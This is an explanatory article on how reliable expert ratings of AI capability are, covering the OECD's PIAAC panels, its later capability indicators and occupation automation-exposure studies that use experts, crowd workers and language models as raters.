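# Can expert panels reliably rate what AI can do?

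## Experts rating a test for adults: the OECD panels of 2016 and 2021

Expert ratings of AI capability are judgments by specialists about which tasks AI systems could perform at a given time. Governments and researchers use them where direct measurements are missing. Structured procedures for collecting and combining these judgments are called expert elicitation. A leading example is the AI and the Future of Skills project, led by Stuart Elliott at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries.

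Policy makers want to compare AI with people to judge which work employers may automate and what schools should teach. AI researchers usually measure their systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a standard score. But according to *Setting the stage*, the first chapter of the OECD's 2023 report *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*, benchmarks exist mainly for areas of current research and leave out tasks that are much too easy or too hard for current systems. Many skills that matter at work therefore have no benchmark. The OECD instead took a test written for people and asked computer scientists which of its questions AI could answer.

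The test is the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which measures literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers among people aged 16 to 65. It places people and questions (called items) on the same 500-point scale. A person has a 67% chance of correctly answering an item at their own score. The OECD's *Reporting the results of the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* gives the example of someone with 300 points in literacy, who will correctly answer 95% of items at 250 and 28% of items at 350. The OECD divides the literacy and numeracy scales into six levels, from below Level 1 to Level 5, and an average person at a given level correctly answers about two-thirds of that level's items.

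Reliability is the degree to which different raters, or the same raters at another time, give the same answer to the same question. Validity is the degree to which a rating or test score measures what it is said to measure. Eleven experts can all agree and all be wrong, so agreement does not establish validity. Disagreement does limit validity, because if six experts say that a system can answer an item and five say it cannot, at least five are mistaken.

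### The 2016 pilot

Elliott (2017) reported the first attempt in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*. Eleven computer scientists met for two days and rated the PIAAC items Yes, Maybe or No, according to whether computers could answer them. They based their ratings on techniques already demonstrated in the literature, even if few workplaces used them yet.

Elliott then compared the ratings with PIAAC's data on workers. By this comparison, 62% of workers in OECD countries used the three skills daily at a level that computers were close to reproducing, and 25% did not use them daily. Only 13% used them daily at a higher level than computers, and this figure became the headline.

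The data on workers came from large national samples, but the line between the 13% and the 62% was based on eleven people's ratings, so the headline figure is only as reliable as those ratings. Elliott called the project exploratory and warned that it did not provide a complete basis for forecasting employment.

### The 2021 repeat and its arithmetic

Five years later the OECD ran the exercise again with 11 experts, six of them from the pilot. This time they had two weeks to complete an online survey of 57 literacy and 56 numeracy items. According to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, they rated each item 0% (a firm No), 25%, 50% (Maybe), 75% or 100% (a firm Yes). They could also answer Don't know.

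The scale combines an expert's judgement of whether AI can do an item with how sure the expert is. An answer of 25% means the expert thinks AI probably cannot do the item, not that AI would get it right a quarter of the time. An expert who thinks AI would succeed on some attempts and fail on others has no obvious answer to choose.

Nobody had built AI systems to take PIAAC, so the experts had to imagine two, one for all the literacy items and one for all the numeracy items. Under the instructions, a hypothetical research team had one year and USD 1 million to adapt current techniques to the test.

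The OECD modelled the procedure on the Delphi method, in which experts rate separately, see the group's answers and may then revise their own. Ten days after the survey, the panel met online for four hours. Each expert had a sheet showing their own ratings next to the group average, and they mainly discussed the items they had disagreed on most. The survey then reopened so that experts could revise their ratings. None of the 11 did, so the published figures are in effect the result of a single round.

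To combine these answers into one score, the OECD counted 0% and 25% as No and 75% and 100% as Yes, and in its main version dropped the rest. An item counts as solvable if more than half of the remaining votes are Yes. AI's score is the share of items that count as solvable, excluding the few ties.

Suppose six experts say Yes to an item and five say No. The majority rule counts the item as solved, while averaging the votes gives it 6/11, or 55%. If every item on the test splits this way, AI scores 100% by majority and 55% by averaging. If one of the six then switches to No on every item, the majority score drops to 0% and the average to 45%.

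In the pilot, Elliott averaged the experts' ratings. For the comparison over time, the OECD recalculated the 2016 ratings by majority, so its 2016 figures differ from those Elliott published. The OECD explains in a note to *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* that a majority score is easier to interpret and uses only items where a majority exists, though it disregards minority opinions. The advantages justify that loss when majorities are large.

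### Literacy: a believable rise

The share of literacy items that a majority of experts judged AI could solve rose from 55% in 2016 to 80% in 2021. It stayed at 100% for the easiest items and rose from 71% to 93% at Level 2 and from 48% to 68% at Level 3. The largest increase, from 20% to 70%, was at Level 4 and above, but the 2021 figure for those levels is based on ten items.

A change of panel members does not explain the rise. Among the six experts who took part both times, the majority score went from 48% to 85%, and five of the six gave higher ratings in 2021. Anyone following the field would have expected a rise, because large pre-trained language models had arrived in 2018.

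The statistical support is weaker than the 25-point jump suggests. The OECD calls the increase in experts' average ratings significant, with p = 0.08 for the two full panels and p = 0.05 for the six repeat experts. Those p-values match one-sided tests, which can detect only a rise. Neither increase would be significant on the usual two-sided test at the 5% level.

At least two-thirds of the experts with a definite opinion agreed on 48 of the 57 items, according to the OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*. When the OECD gave less weight to the more hesitant answers of 25% and 75%, the number of items that passed the two-thirds mark fell to 30. A fifth of the literacy answers were "Maybe" or "Don't know".

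### Numeracy: two camps

The same 11 experts, with the same instructions, could not agree about numeracy. The OECD therefore recruited four more experts, all specialists in the mathematical reasoning of AI, who rated the numeracy items in September 2022. It gave them more guidance than it had given the original panel, including a description of the skills PIAAC is meant to test and nine example items, and asked them to describe one system that could handle the whole numeracy test before they rated the items.

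Adding four specialists did not settle the matter. In the OECD's first account, one was very negative, one was mostly positive and two were in between. A later OECD volume describes the mostly positive one as mostly negative. The four specialists' combined ratings were close to those of the original 11, and the OECD pooled the ratings of all 15.

By majority vote, the 15 experts rated AI as able to solve 66% of the numeracy items. But five of them gave average ratings between 0% and 20%, and four gave averages between 80% and 100%. Two-thirds of the 15 agreed on only 18 of the 56 items, and on just three when the OECD gave less weight to hesitant answers.

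The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* puts the average size of the majority at 62% in numeracy and 78% in literacy. Because a majority can never be smaller than half, these figures need to be compared with what chance would produce. Without the Maybe and Don't know answers, each numeracy item has about 13 votes. If 13 people each tossed a coin, the larger side would hold 61% of them on average. For literacy, with about nine votes per item, the figure would be 64%. The literacy panel therefore agreed far more than chance would produce, while the numeracy panel agreed hardly more than chance.

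The numeracy experts disagreed systematically. One camp answered No to almost every item, and the other answered Yes to almost every item. Their votes roughly cancelled out, so about six experts in the middle decided most items, often by a single vote.

The experts agreed less about numeracy than about literacy, but they were more confident in their numeracy answers. Only 12% of those answers were Maybe or Don't know, compared with 20% in literacy.

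### Why the numeracy score fell

The majority score for numeracy fell from about 80% in 2016 to 66% in 2021. On the hardest items, it fell by 35 percentage points. Computers did not get worse at arithmetic in those five years, and the OECD itself calls the result implausible.

Part of the fall comes from the majority rule. Where votes are nearly even, a difference of one or two votes changes the result on many items. When the OECD averaged the ratings instead, it found a smaller decline on the harder items.

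The rest depends on who was in the room. Here are the average numeracy ratings of the six experts who served on both panels:

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |

Four of the six experts who served on both panels raised their ratings, three of them by a lot, and Hobbs's ratings barely changed. The majority score for Level 3 items, counting only these six experts' votes, rose from 54% to 93%. The full panel's score must therefore have fallen largely because the nine people who joined in 2021 and 2022 gave lower ratings than the five who had left.

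Rus is the exception, with a drop of 68 points. The plain average of the six rises from 58% to 67% with him included, and from 56% to 80% without him. The change among all six is not significant in the OECD's test (p = 0.65), which is unsurprising given such a large drop in a group of six.

Rus explained that he rated the same items lower in 2021 because he had assumed a much more general system than in 2016, one that would have to handle such tasks as flexibly as people do. He had not concluded that AI had deteriorated. His literacy ratings fell for the same reason.

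Another explanation from the OECD is that experts in 2016 knew little about AI's mathematical abilities and overestimated them, which would mean the true level hardly changed between the two panels. This may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with the large gains that Forbus, Graesser and Davis all reported.

### Narrow systems and general ones

One numeracy item shows how Rus's difficulty divided the whole panel. Test-takers see a logbook in which a salesperson records the miles driven on work trips, and they have to work out the travel expenses due for the last trip. To do so, they multiply the miles by a rate per mile and add a fixed daily amount. PIAAC places the item at Level 2, with a difficulty of 250 points.

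Some experts gave this question high ratings, arguing that a general question-answering system could answer it if a team trained it further on enough similar tables. Others gave it low ratings. They accepted that this approach might work for the one question, but argued that solving all the numeracy problems and combining the solutions in one system would take far more effort.

The earlier arithmetic about mistaken experts does not apply here, because experts who answered Yes about a narrow system and experts who answered No about a general one could all have been right.

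The instructions asked for one system per subject, so an expert who judged each item in isolation was departing from them. But experts could follow the instructions and still interpret "one system" in ways that led to very different ratings. One of the optimists proposed a set of dedicated programs, each trained on one type of question, with a classifier to send every item to the right program. Such a system might pass the test, though the experts expected it to be brittle if the questions changed slightly. Some of the low raters had in mind a model trained on text, images and other formats together, which was still under development.

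The same disagreement affected the literacy ratings, but less. Some experts thought that "shallow" processing, which matches words in the question to words in the text, would be enough for certain items. Others required a system that interprets meaning, and gave lower ratings. But literacy items resemble the problems that language researchers already work on, and the experts knew how systems performed on those. Numeracy items used maps, tables, graphs and pictures, and few researchers had tried anything similar, so an expert's rating depended more on the system they chose to imagine.

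### Whether the experts really agreed

The OECD sums up the numeracy discussions as "quantitative disagreement, qualitative agreement". In its reading, the experts agreed that developers with enough training data could build narrow solutions for the test items, but that an AI with general mathematical ability was still out of reach. Their ratings differed because they had different systems in mind.

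The pattern of the ratings gives this some support. If the experts had disagreed about what AI could do with tables or maps, they should have split differently from item to item. Instead, some experts gave consistently high ratings and others consistently low ones. General optimism or pessimism about AI would produce the same pattern, however, so the change in Rus's ratings is better evidence. They moved by 68 points in five years, a shift too large to be easily explained by temperament, which seldom changes that much, and he gave his reason for it.

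The four specialists' ratings come closest to testing whether unclear scope caused the disagreement. The specialists had clearer instructions and found the scope clear, but their ratings still diverged. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) measures the spread with the standard deviation of the experts' average ratings, which was 35.1 points among the 11 numeracy raters of 2021 and 24.0 among the four specialists. That is an improvement, but the spread is still about the same as in the 2016 pilot (22.3) and well above the 14.5 to 17.3 points found in literacy and in a later exercise with science questions. Four people are also too few to measure a spread precisely.

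The OECD had another explanation for the remaining disagreement. Research on mathematical reasoning was moving fast in 2022, and the three specialists with middling to high ratings argued that a development project would probably succeed within the year. The lowest rater judged existing techniques, which could not yet pass, but he agreed that AI would probably get there within a year. His approach fit a strict reading of the instructions, which allowed time for engineering with existing techniques but not for new research. So this disagreement, too, may have been more about the question than about AI. That explanation is reasonable, but it was the second time the OECD had attributed a disagreement to a flaw in the instructions that it identified only afterwards.

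Some of the disagreement was about the technology, so rewording the instructions would not have resolved it. In the literacy discussion, the optimists said that a budget above USD 10 million would be enough to build systems that master the test. The pessimists answered that money was not the obstacle and that a general system needed major advances in research.

None of the 11 experts revised their ratings, which also counts against the OECD's reading. By the end of the four-hour meeting, they knew they had been imagining different systems, and they could have reopened the survey to correct the ratings if they thought these misrepresented a shared view. They may not have wanted to go through 113 items again. But then the evidence that they agreed is the OECD's summary of a discussion and some written comments, and the OECD concedes that there was no time for every expert to describe the system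 they had in mind.

The 2021 and 2022 surveys could have tested the OECD's claim directly by asking experts whether a system trained on similar items could answer each item and, separately, whether a single system could answer it along with unfamiliar items of the same kind. If the claim is right, the two groups of experts should largely agree on each question. The surveys asked for only one rating per item, so the claim remains plausible for much of the numeracy gap and untested for the rest.

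Even if the claim is correct, the 66% figure estimates the performance of neither narrow nor general systems, because it pools votes about both. The OECD urged caution about the figure but still used it to discuss employment. It placed AI above adults at Level 2 on most numeracy items and near adults at Level 3 on some. Across the countries in the survey, 27% of the workforce uses numeracy daily and has a proficiency of Level 2 or lower. Including workers at Level 3 raises the share to 44%.

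## How the OECD changed its method: larger surveys, work tasks and capability scales

In 2022 the OECD tried more experts, different tests and new instructions. The experts' ratings still did not agree well enough for the OECD's purposes, and it moved on to five-level scales that experts fill in partly from published test results.

### Ways of combining experts' answers

Baret, Révai and colleagues describe ways to collect expert judgements in the methods chapter of the OECD's 2023 volume. The simplest is a one-shot survey, in which experts answer alone and the organisers average the answers. At the other extreme, a facilitator leads a discussion until the group agrees on an answer, as in the Sheffield method. A survey can include many experts and questions, but the experts cannot correct each other's misreadings. A discussion allows them to do this, but if it is badly run, it may make the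 group overconfident or push its members to conform.

The Delphi method, on which the OECD modelled its 2021 survey, lies between these extremes. In the nominal group technique, a similar method used face to face, experts estimate privately, discuss, and then estimate privately again.

The "classical method" tests experts with seed questions, to which the organisers already know the answers, and gives more weight to those who do well. A protocol called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines this weighting with a discussion, which is mainly meant to make sure that everyone understands the questions in the same way.

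The OECD wanted its experts to talk to each other because one test item may involve both language and images, no researcher follows every subfield, and sometimes only one person on a panel knows of a system that can do the task. In a classical Delphi, that person has no easy way to tell the others. They could do so at a two-day meeting like the one in 2016, but such meetings are expensive and leave little time for reflection, and the pandemic made them impossible in 2020 and 2021. The OECD therefore followed its surveys with an online meeting and called this a modified Delphi.

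Experts could also revise their ratings after the meeting, but nobody did, and the OECD dropped the option from later studies. Baret and colleagues report that experts often explained during the meetings how they would now change their ratings. The data did not include these spoken corrections. Some experts may have felt that they had already corrected their ratings aloud, which weakens the objection that the 2021 panel could have corrected its numeracy ratings and chose not to.

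### Equal weight for every expert

The OECD did not weight experts by performance in any of these studies. According to its volume on methods, it combined the ratings in two ways, by majority and by simple average, both of which count every expert equally. In 2021 it gave hesitant answers less weight, but this weighted answers by confidence, which may be unrelated to accuracy.

Baret and colleagues mention two drawbacks of performance weights. Valid weights are hard to obtain, and experts may resent being tested. The first drawback is serious for AI because seed questions must resemble the real ones and have known answers, and an expert who has read the relevant benchmark results would be recalling the answer rather than making a judgment.

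Even so, the numeracy split shows what the OECD lost by not weighting experts by their performance on seed questions. Suppose half a panel rates an item at 90% and the other half at 10%. Equal weights give 50%, which nobody on the panel believes. Giving the optimists twice the weight because they did better on the seed questions would produce 63%, while doing the same for the pessimists would produce 37%.

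Even without turning the seed scores into weights, the OECD could have used them to see which camp had the better record on similar questions. It could also have checked whether the experts were well calibrated, meaning that about three-quarters of the items they rate at 75% turn out to be solvable. Without seed questions, the panels' ratings showed how far the experts agreed but not who was right.

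### More experts: the science survey

For its next trial, the OECD used 20 published science questions from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), its test of 15-year-olds. Twelve of its regular experts rated the questions and discussed the results. The OECD then tried to recruit a much larger group to rate the same questions online, without contact with each other. It hoped that random errors would cancel out across many judgements and that the raters could not sway one another.

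The OECD had difficulty recruiting experts. It approached about 170 people, 119 of them recommended by its regular panel. Forty-four answered the first email, but only 18 completed the survey, about one in ten of those approached. The 52% response rate in Baret and colleagues' chapter counts only people who had already answered the first email. Fifteen graduate students also completed the survey, making up nearly half of the larger group of 33.

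The OECD also tested what would persuade experts to take part. It randomly divided the 44 who had answered into four groups of 11 and offered one group EUR 800, another co-authorship of a future report, another both, and the last nothing. More than half of the group offered only money finished the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of the group offered only co-authorship. The group offered both had the highest completion rate. The groups were small, so the gap between money and co-authorship could be as little as six people against two. But the two groups offered money supplied at least 13 of the 18 completed surveys, so money probably mattered.

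The regular experts' average confidence that AI could solve the questions was 78% for the easy ones, 62% for the medium ones and 56% for the hard ones. The new group's averages were 73%, 53% and 45%. Because the two sets of ratings were similar and varied about as much from expert to expert, the OECD concluded that more experts "do not add value to the results".

The data do not fully support that conclusion. A larger survey reduces the random error in the group's average, but it does not make individual experts agree more, so the spread should stay similar. With a standard deviation of 16 points, roughly what the OECD found in literacy and science, the average of 12 experts has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and the average of 33 has one of about 2.8. The larger group's average was therefore probably more stable, although the OECD did not repeat the survey to check.

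They were also lower at every level of difficulty, including by 11 points on the hard questions. Group size may not be the reason, because the new group, unlike the regular panel, included many students and did not see the questions in advance.

The OECD's argument that experts are hard to recruit is much stronger. It wanted to repeat its ratings every few years, but qualified people were scarce and busy, and those in industry were often uncomfortable taking part because of business secrecy. Giving each expert only some of the questions would have shortened the survey but required even more experts. The OECD decided to stay with small groups it already knew.

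### Rating work tasks

School tests cover little of the physical and social side of work, so in July 2022 the OECD asked 12 experts to rate 13 tasks from German and American exams for six occupations. Kalamova describes the results in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*. Two of the tasks were written knowledge questions, and the rest were practical, such as designing a product, machining a metal part or giving a manicure. Using the same scale from 0% to 100% as in 2021, the experts first judged whether AI could achieve the same result as a person, whatever steps it took. They then judged which of each task's subtasks AI could carry out independently.

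Average confidence ranged from 10% to 92%. It was high for the dental assistant's tasks, which mostly required finding information, and much lower for tasks that needed precise hand movements or advanced reasoning. On nine of the 13 tasks, at least seven experts agreed, judging that AI could do four and could not do the other five.

Kalamova calls this a full consensus, which is too strong. If 12 people each tossed a coin for every task, seven or more would match on about ten of the 13 tasks. The experts could also answer Maybe or Don't know, which makes seven matching votes harder to reach, but reaching seven on nine tasks is still weak evidence of agreement.

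The averages are better evidence, because random votes would put most tasks near 50%, and an average of 10% or 92% is possible only if nearly everyone leans the same way. The panel also had no camps like those in numeracy, and ten of the 12 experts had overall averages between 40% and 60%.

Tasks with short descriptions tended to get higher ratings. The experts gave an average rating of 35% to manicure, which had a short description, and 19% to chemical waving (perming hair), which had a detailed one. Kalamova offers two explanations. A short description may leave out the difficult parts and make a task look simpler than it is. Or the tasks with short descriptions may have been easier, because a manicure raises fewer safety concerns than working with chemicals on someone's head and may need less dexterity.

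The study cannot separate these explanations because each task had only one description. The OECD could have tested them by writing a long and a short description of the same task and randomly assigning experts to one or the other. Still, two details give some independent reason to suspect the descriptions. One task was to make a 3D computer model of a part, but the description did not identify the part, and some experts searched the internet for missing details about the work.

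### Why 18 capabilities confused the raters

In the first discussion, experts seemed to agree about which abilities each task required and how good AI was at them. In September 2022 the OECD therefore asked them to rate nine of the tasks again, one capability at a time. It took a list of 18 capabilities from a 2017 report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, and selected those relevant to each task. For each capability, experts used a three-level scale to rate current AI and what the task demands of a human worker. A task's score was the share of its capabilities in which AI matched or exceeded the human requirement.

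This score weights every capability equally. A robot that met nine of ten requirements for perming hair but could not handle the hair would score 90%.

The experts' more basic complaints were that the categories were vague and overlapping, and the list supports their criticism. The examples for the lowest level of "social and emotional sensing" are object detection, light status and temperature, the same as for basic "sensory perception". The lowest level of "natural language generation" includes web crawl results, which the experts thought belonged under information retrieval. Many of the top levels are described only as "high human-like", with no threshold for what counts as human-like.

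The experts were also unsure what they were rating. Some could not tell whether the question was about AI's language ability in general or its ability in that particular task. Others asked whether they should imagine a general-purpose humanoid robot or a machine built for one job, and whether it would work alone or assist a person. Much the same confusion had divided the numeracy panel, and here it arose for every capability. Many experts answered "Don't know". They asked for clearer definitions, concrete examples and at least five levels.

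### From rating questions to reading the evidence

By 2023 the OECD had seen the same problem in several studies. Baret and colleagues report generally low values of kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, but do not give the figures. In most of the education-test studies, between 39% and 54% of the questions drew uncertain ratings from at least a fifth of the experts.

The experts had also repeatedly cited benchmark results to justify their ratings. The OECD decided to collect such results directly and use experts mainly to select and interpret them, and to fill gaps where no results existed.

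The OECD published the resulting AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The nine scales cover language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; critical thinking and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking); knowledge, learning and memory; vision; the handling of objects; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved at level 1 to everything that people can do in that area at level 5.

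According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The OECD rates AI at the highest level it can perform robustly and reliably in all aspects of the capability. The rating describes the state of the art as a whole, so a particular system may lack some of those aspects. Standard benchmarks often exist for the middle levels, but experts supply estimates for many of the higher ones.

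### The language scale

Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro wrote the language scale. Graesser had served on both PIAAC panels. The scale combines six dimensions: the meaning a system can handle, its modalities (such as text and speech), its range of languages, and its ability to use knowledge, reason and learn.

| Level | What a system can do | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords in written text, in one language, by rules that people wrote | Keyword search |
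| 2 | Produces grammatical language and solves basic problems, using one body of text; handles two modalities in the major languages | Analysing sentence structure |
| 3 | Interprets and produces correct meanings reliably, using several bodies of text; shows some logic and social reasoning; improves when developers train it further | Scoring essays, classifying texts |
| 4 | Interprets context and uses knowledge on the scale of the web; handles all modalities and some languages with little available data; learns continuously | Dialogue |
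| 5 | Captures style, tone and humour; combines up-to-date knowledge with critical thinking; learns any language from a small sample | Describing videos, structured reasoning |

The OECD puts the most advanced language models of the time, such as the one behind ChatGPT, at roughly level 3. Researchers divide the field into roughly 40 types of task, including translation and question answering. To reach the rating, the three experts sampled half of these types and examined at least one major benchmark or shared research task for each. They found that the models had excellent knowledge of the world but struggled with reasoning and subtleties of language, and stopped learning once their training ended. Apple's Siri, which had weaker knowledge, reasoning and language skills, received a low level 2.

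The level 3 rating depends on both the benchmarks and the requirement that AI master every aspect of a level. ChatGPT can hold a dialogue, which is a typical level 4 task, and its very broad knowledge is also closer to level 4. But on a strict reading of the requirement, a model that cannot learn continuously stays at level 3 however well it writes, translates or reasons. The rating is therefore more useful for showing what AI still lacks than for measuring how well it uses language.

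Few benchmarks cover the full complexity of social interaction, so the experts compared well-known systems with the descriptions of the levels. They put both GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2. GPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems.

The OECD found no comprehensive benchmark for creativity. It says that recent models produce surprising outputs, a level 3 quality, but then states that most generative systems struggle to produce them.

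### Reviews and updates

The OECD released the indicators as a beta version and listed weaknesses that the review had identified. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so the same level can mean different things on different scales. Some capabilities overlap. The scales also need more consistent benchmarks, a way to account for several AI systems working together, and a procedure for regular updates.

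The OECD's description of its method gives no figure for how closely the experts agreed on the levels, and neither do its entries for language, social interaction, problem solving and creativity. In 2021, readers could see each expert's average rating and find that the experts were split into two groups on numeracy. Writing a scale together may have helped the experts settle what they were rating, but reporting only a single level, such as "level 3", makes any remaining disagreement harder to see.

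The ratings date from November 2024. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* explains that they do not cover newer "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering. This omission matters most for scales such as language, where weak reasoning was one of the main reasons for the rating.

The OECD planned to update the indicators for the first time at the beginning of 2026. That year it also planned to launch a monthly survey of experts, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, to cover capabilities that public benchmarks miss. Early in 2026, the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described the indicators as a beta version and listed keeping them up to date as a priority for the year.

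By mid-2026 the page for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project listed no new ratings and no survey results. Its newest publication was a May paper, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which compares the indicators with the requirements of occupations.

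## Rating occupations: workshops, crowd workers and language models

Other researchers were rating occupations long before the OECD's 2026 paper. They judge what AI could do in each job, or in each part of a job, and combine the ratings with employment figures to get national totals. Most take their job descriptions from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks and abilities each requires. The result is usually an exposure index, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. People often misread this index as a forecast of job losses.

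### From 70 labels to 47% of jobs

The best-known estimate, from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), is that 47% of US jobs are at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne derived it from labels for 70 occupations. Drawing on a workshop at Oxford University's engineering department, they and a group of machine-learning researchers read each occupation's O*NET description and labelled the occupation 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could perform all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about.

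Frey and Osborne used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702 occupations. They described each occupation by nine O*NET variables for aspects of work they considered hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. The model estimated from the 70 labels how these variables relate to automatability, and gave every occupation a probability of being automatable. Occupations above 0.7 counted as high-risk, and they employed 47% of US workers. Frey and Osborne thought these jobs might become automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", but did not try to forecast how employment would change.

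To test the model, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, the model ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time. The labels therefore follow a pattern in the O*NET variables. But the test compared the model with the experts' labels, so it could not show whether those labels were right. It probably also overstates the model's accuracy, because the experts had left out the occupations they were less sure about.

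Sometimes the model contradicted the experts. *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence*, published by the US think tank American Action Forum, points out that the experts labelled restaurant servers 0, but the model gave them a probability of 94%. Frey and Osborne expected the model to correct some mistaken labels, but without outside evidence nobody can tell whether this is a correction or a new mistake. The think tank also objects that choosing the occupations experts are confident about does not remove a bias they share.

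The raters may well have shared an assumption. According to *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the ILO, the UN's labour agency, experts of that period expected AI to keep failing at non-routine mental work and at most creative and social work, whereas newer indices rate writing and analysis as highly exposed. In Frey and Osborne's study, both the labels and the choice of the nine variables reflect this assumption, so the model would have reproduced the labels well even if the assumption was wrong.

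### Why other economists found 9% and 14%

People with the same job title often do different work. One bookkeeper enters invoices all day, while another spends half the day with clients. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn argued in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) that a single score per occupation hides such differences. They used PIAAC, a survey that asks workers what they do in their jobs, to estimate how Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities vary with workers' tasks. They then calculated a probability for each worker and found that, across 21 OECD countries, an average of 9% of workers had a probability above 0.7.

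*Automation, Skills Use and Training* (Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018) matched the original 70 labels to Canadian workers' answers in PIAAC. Its model, applied to 32 countries, gave 14% of workers a probability of automation above 0.7 and another 32% a probability between 0.5 and 0.7.

Because of the cut-off, the unit of analysis greatly affects how many people count as high-risk. Suppose an occupation employs 100 people, 40 with a probability of 0.9 and 60 with a probability of 0.6. The average is 0.72, so a study of occupations counts all 100 as high-risk, while a study of workers counts only 40, even though the average risk is the same in both.

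Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn measured this effect for the United States in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017). When they treated all workers in an occupation alike, 38% were at high risk. When they allowed for differences between workers, the figure fell to 9%. Allowing for these differences therefore accounts for about 29 percentage points of the gap between 47% and 9%, and other differences in data and modelling account for the remaining nine.

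All three teams relied on the same 70 expert labels, either directly or through Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so none of the gap comes from the labels. If the labels are wrong, the two lower figures are unreliable too.

Frey and Osborne replied that their method also accounts for tasks, because the O*NET variables describe what each job demands. They objected that Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's model included workers' personal characteristics, such as age and education. This is a fair criticism, since a driver's education does not affect whether a machine can do the driving. But the criticism does not answer the point that two people in the same occupation may do different tasks.

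### Crowd workers and human abilities

The index by Felten, Raj and Seamans links 10 applications of AI, such as image recognition, to 52 human abilities and about 800 occupations (Seamans, 2024). Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, judged whether each application was related to each ability, but no one rated the occupations directly. An ability's exposure is the sum of its links to the 10 applications. An occupation's score is the average exposure of its abilities, weighted by how much the job needs each one according to O*NET.

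The crowd workers did not have to know much about AI. To see whether this mattered, the researchers checked reliability by comparing the full sample's answers with those of people who had graduate degrees or a background in computer science or engineering. They also compared the scores with the AI skills that employers ask for in job advertisements, which is closer to a test of validity. But employers ask for AI skills when they want people to build or use AI, and they may not advertise a job if AI can do it.

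### One rubric for people and GPT-4

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked whether a large language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. Their rubric has three main labels:

- **E0:** the model saves too little time or makes the result worse.
- **E1:** the model alone, used through something like ChatGPT, at least halves the time.
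- **E2:** the model alone does not halve the time, but additional software built on it could.

They turned the labels into three scores, where E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with those labels:

α = E1  
β = E1 + 0.5 × E2  
ζ = E1 + E2

An occupation might have 20 equally important tasks, of which six are directly exposed and eight need extra software. Its score is 0.30 if the eight count as zero (α), 0.50 if they count half (β) and 0.70 if they count in full (ζ).

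This choice greatly changes the national figures. According to the human labels, 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed to the model alone, but the share rises to 49% when software that developers could build on top of the model counts in full. To assign the E2 label, annotators had to imagine such software, much as the OECD's panels had to imagine systems for taking PIAAC.

Eloundou and colleagues labelled many of the physical activities themselves. Contractors who had reviewed language-model outputs for OpenAI labelled most of the rest, usually without seeing which occupation an activity belonged to. Not knowing the occupation caused problems with activities such as "Execute sales or other financial transactions", which O*NET lists for both casino cashiers, who handle cash in person, and online merchants.

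GPT-4 then applied a similar rubric to 19,265 tasks. The table compares its labels with the human ones. The chance column shows how often the labels would match if people and GPT-4 had assigned them to tasks at random, each using every label as often as they actually did.

| Score | Agreement between GPT-4 and humans | Expected by chance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 80.8% | 75% | 0.22 |
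| β | 65.6% | 39% | 0.59 |
| ζ | 82.1% | 50% | 0.65 |

The 80.8% agreement on α looks high mainly because GPT-4 and the human raters each left about 85% of tasks out of E1. Going by the published shares, GPT-4 gave an E1 to only about a third of the tasks that people labelled E1. They agreed much better on which tasks had any exposure.

The study's agreement table doesn't show how often two human annotators agreed, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 disagreed with people more than people disagreed with each other. The table does compare GPT-4's labels under two wordings of the rubric, and they matched on 76% of tasks.

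Even perfect agreement between people and GPT-4 would not show that either was right. Eloundou and colleagues had adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to human labels, so some of the agreement came from that adjustment. GPT-4 had also learned from text written by people. Both sets of raters relied on short task descriptions, which may have inflated their ratings, as in the OECD's study of work tasks. Eloundou and colleagues say that neither set of labels is definitive.

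### Different models, different ratings

Language models can rate thousands of tasks cheaply, so many researchers now use them in place of human raters. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* describes a test in which economists gave the same task descriptions to GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. When the economists compared the ratings with local employment data, their conclusions reversed depending on which model's ratings they used.

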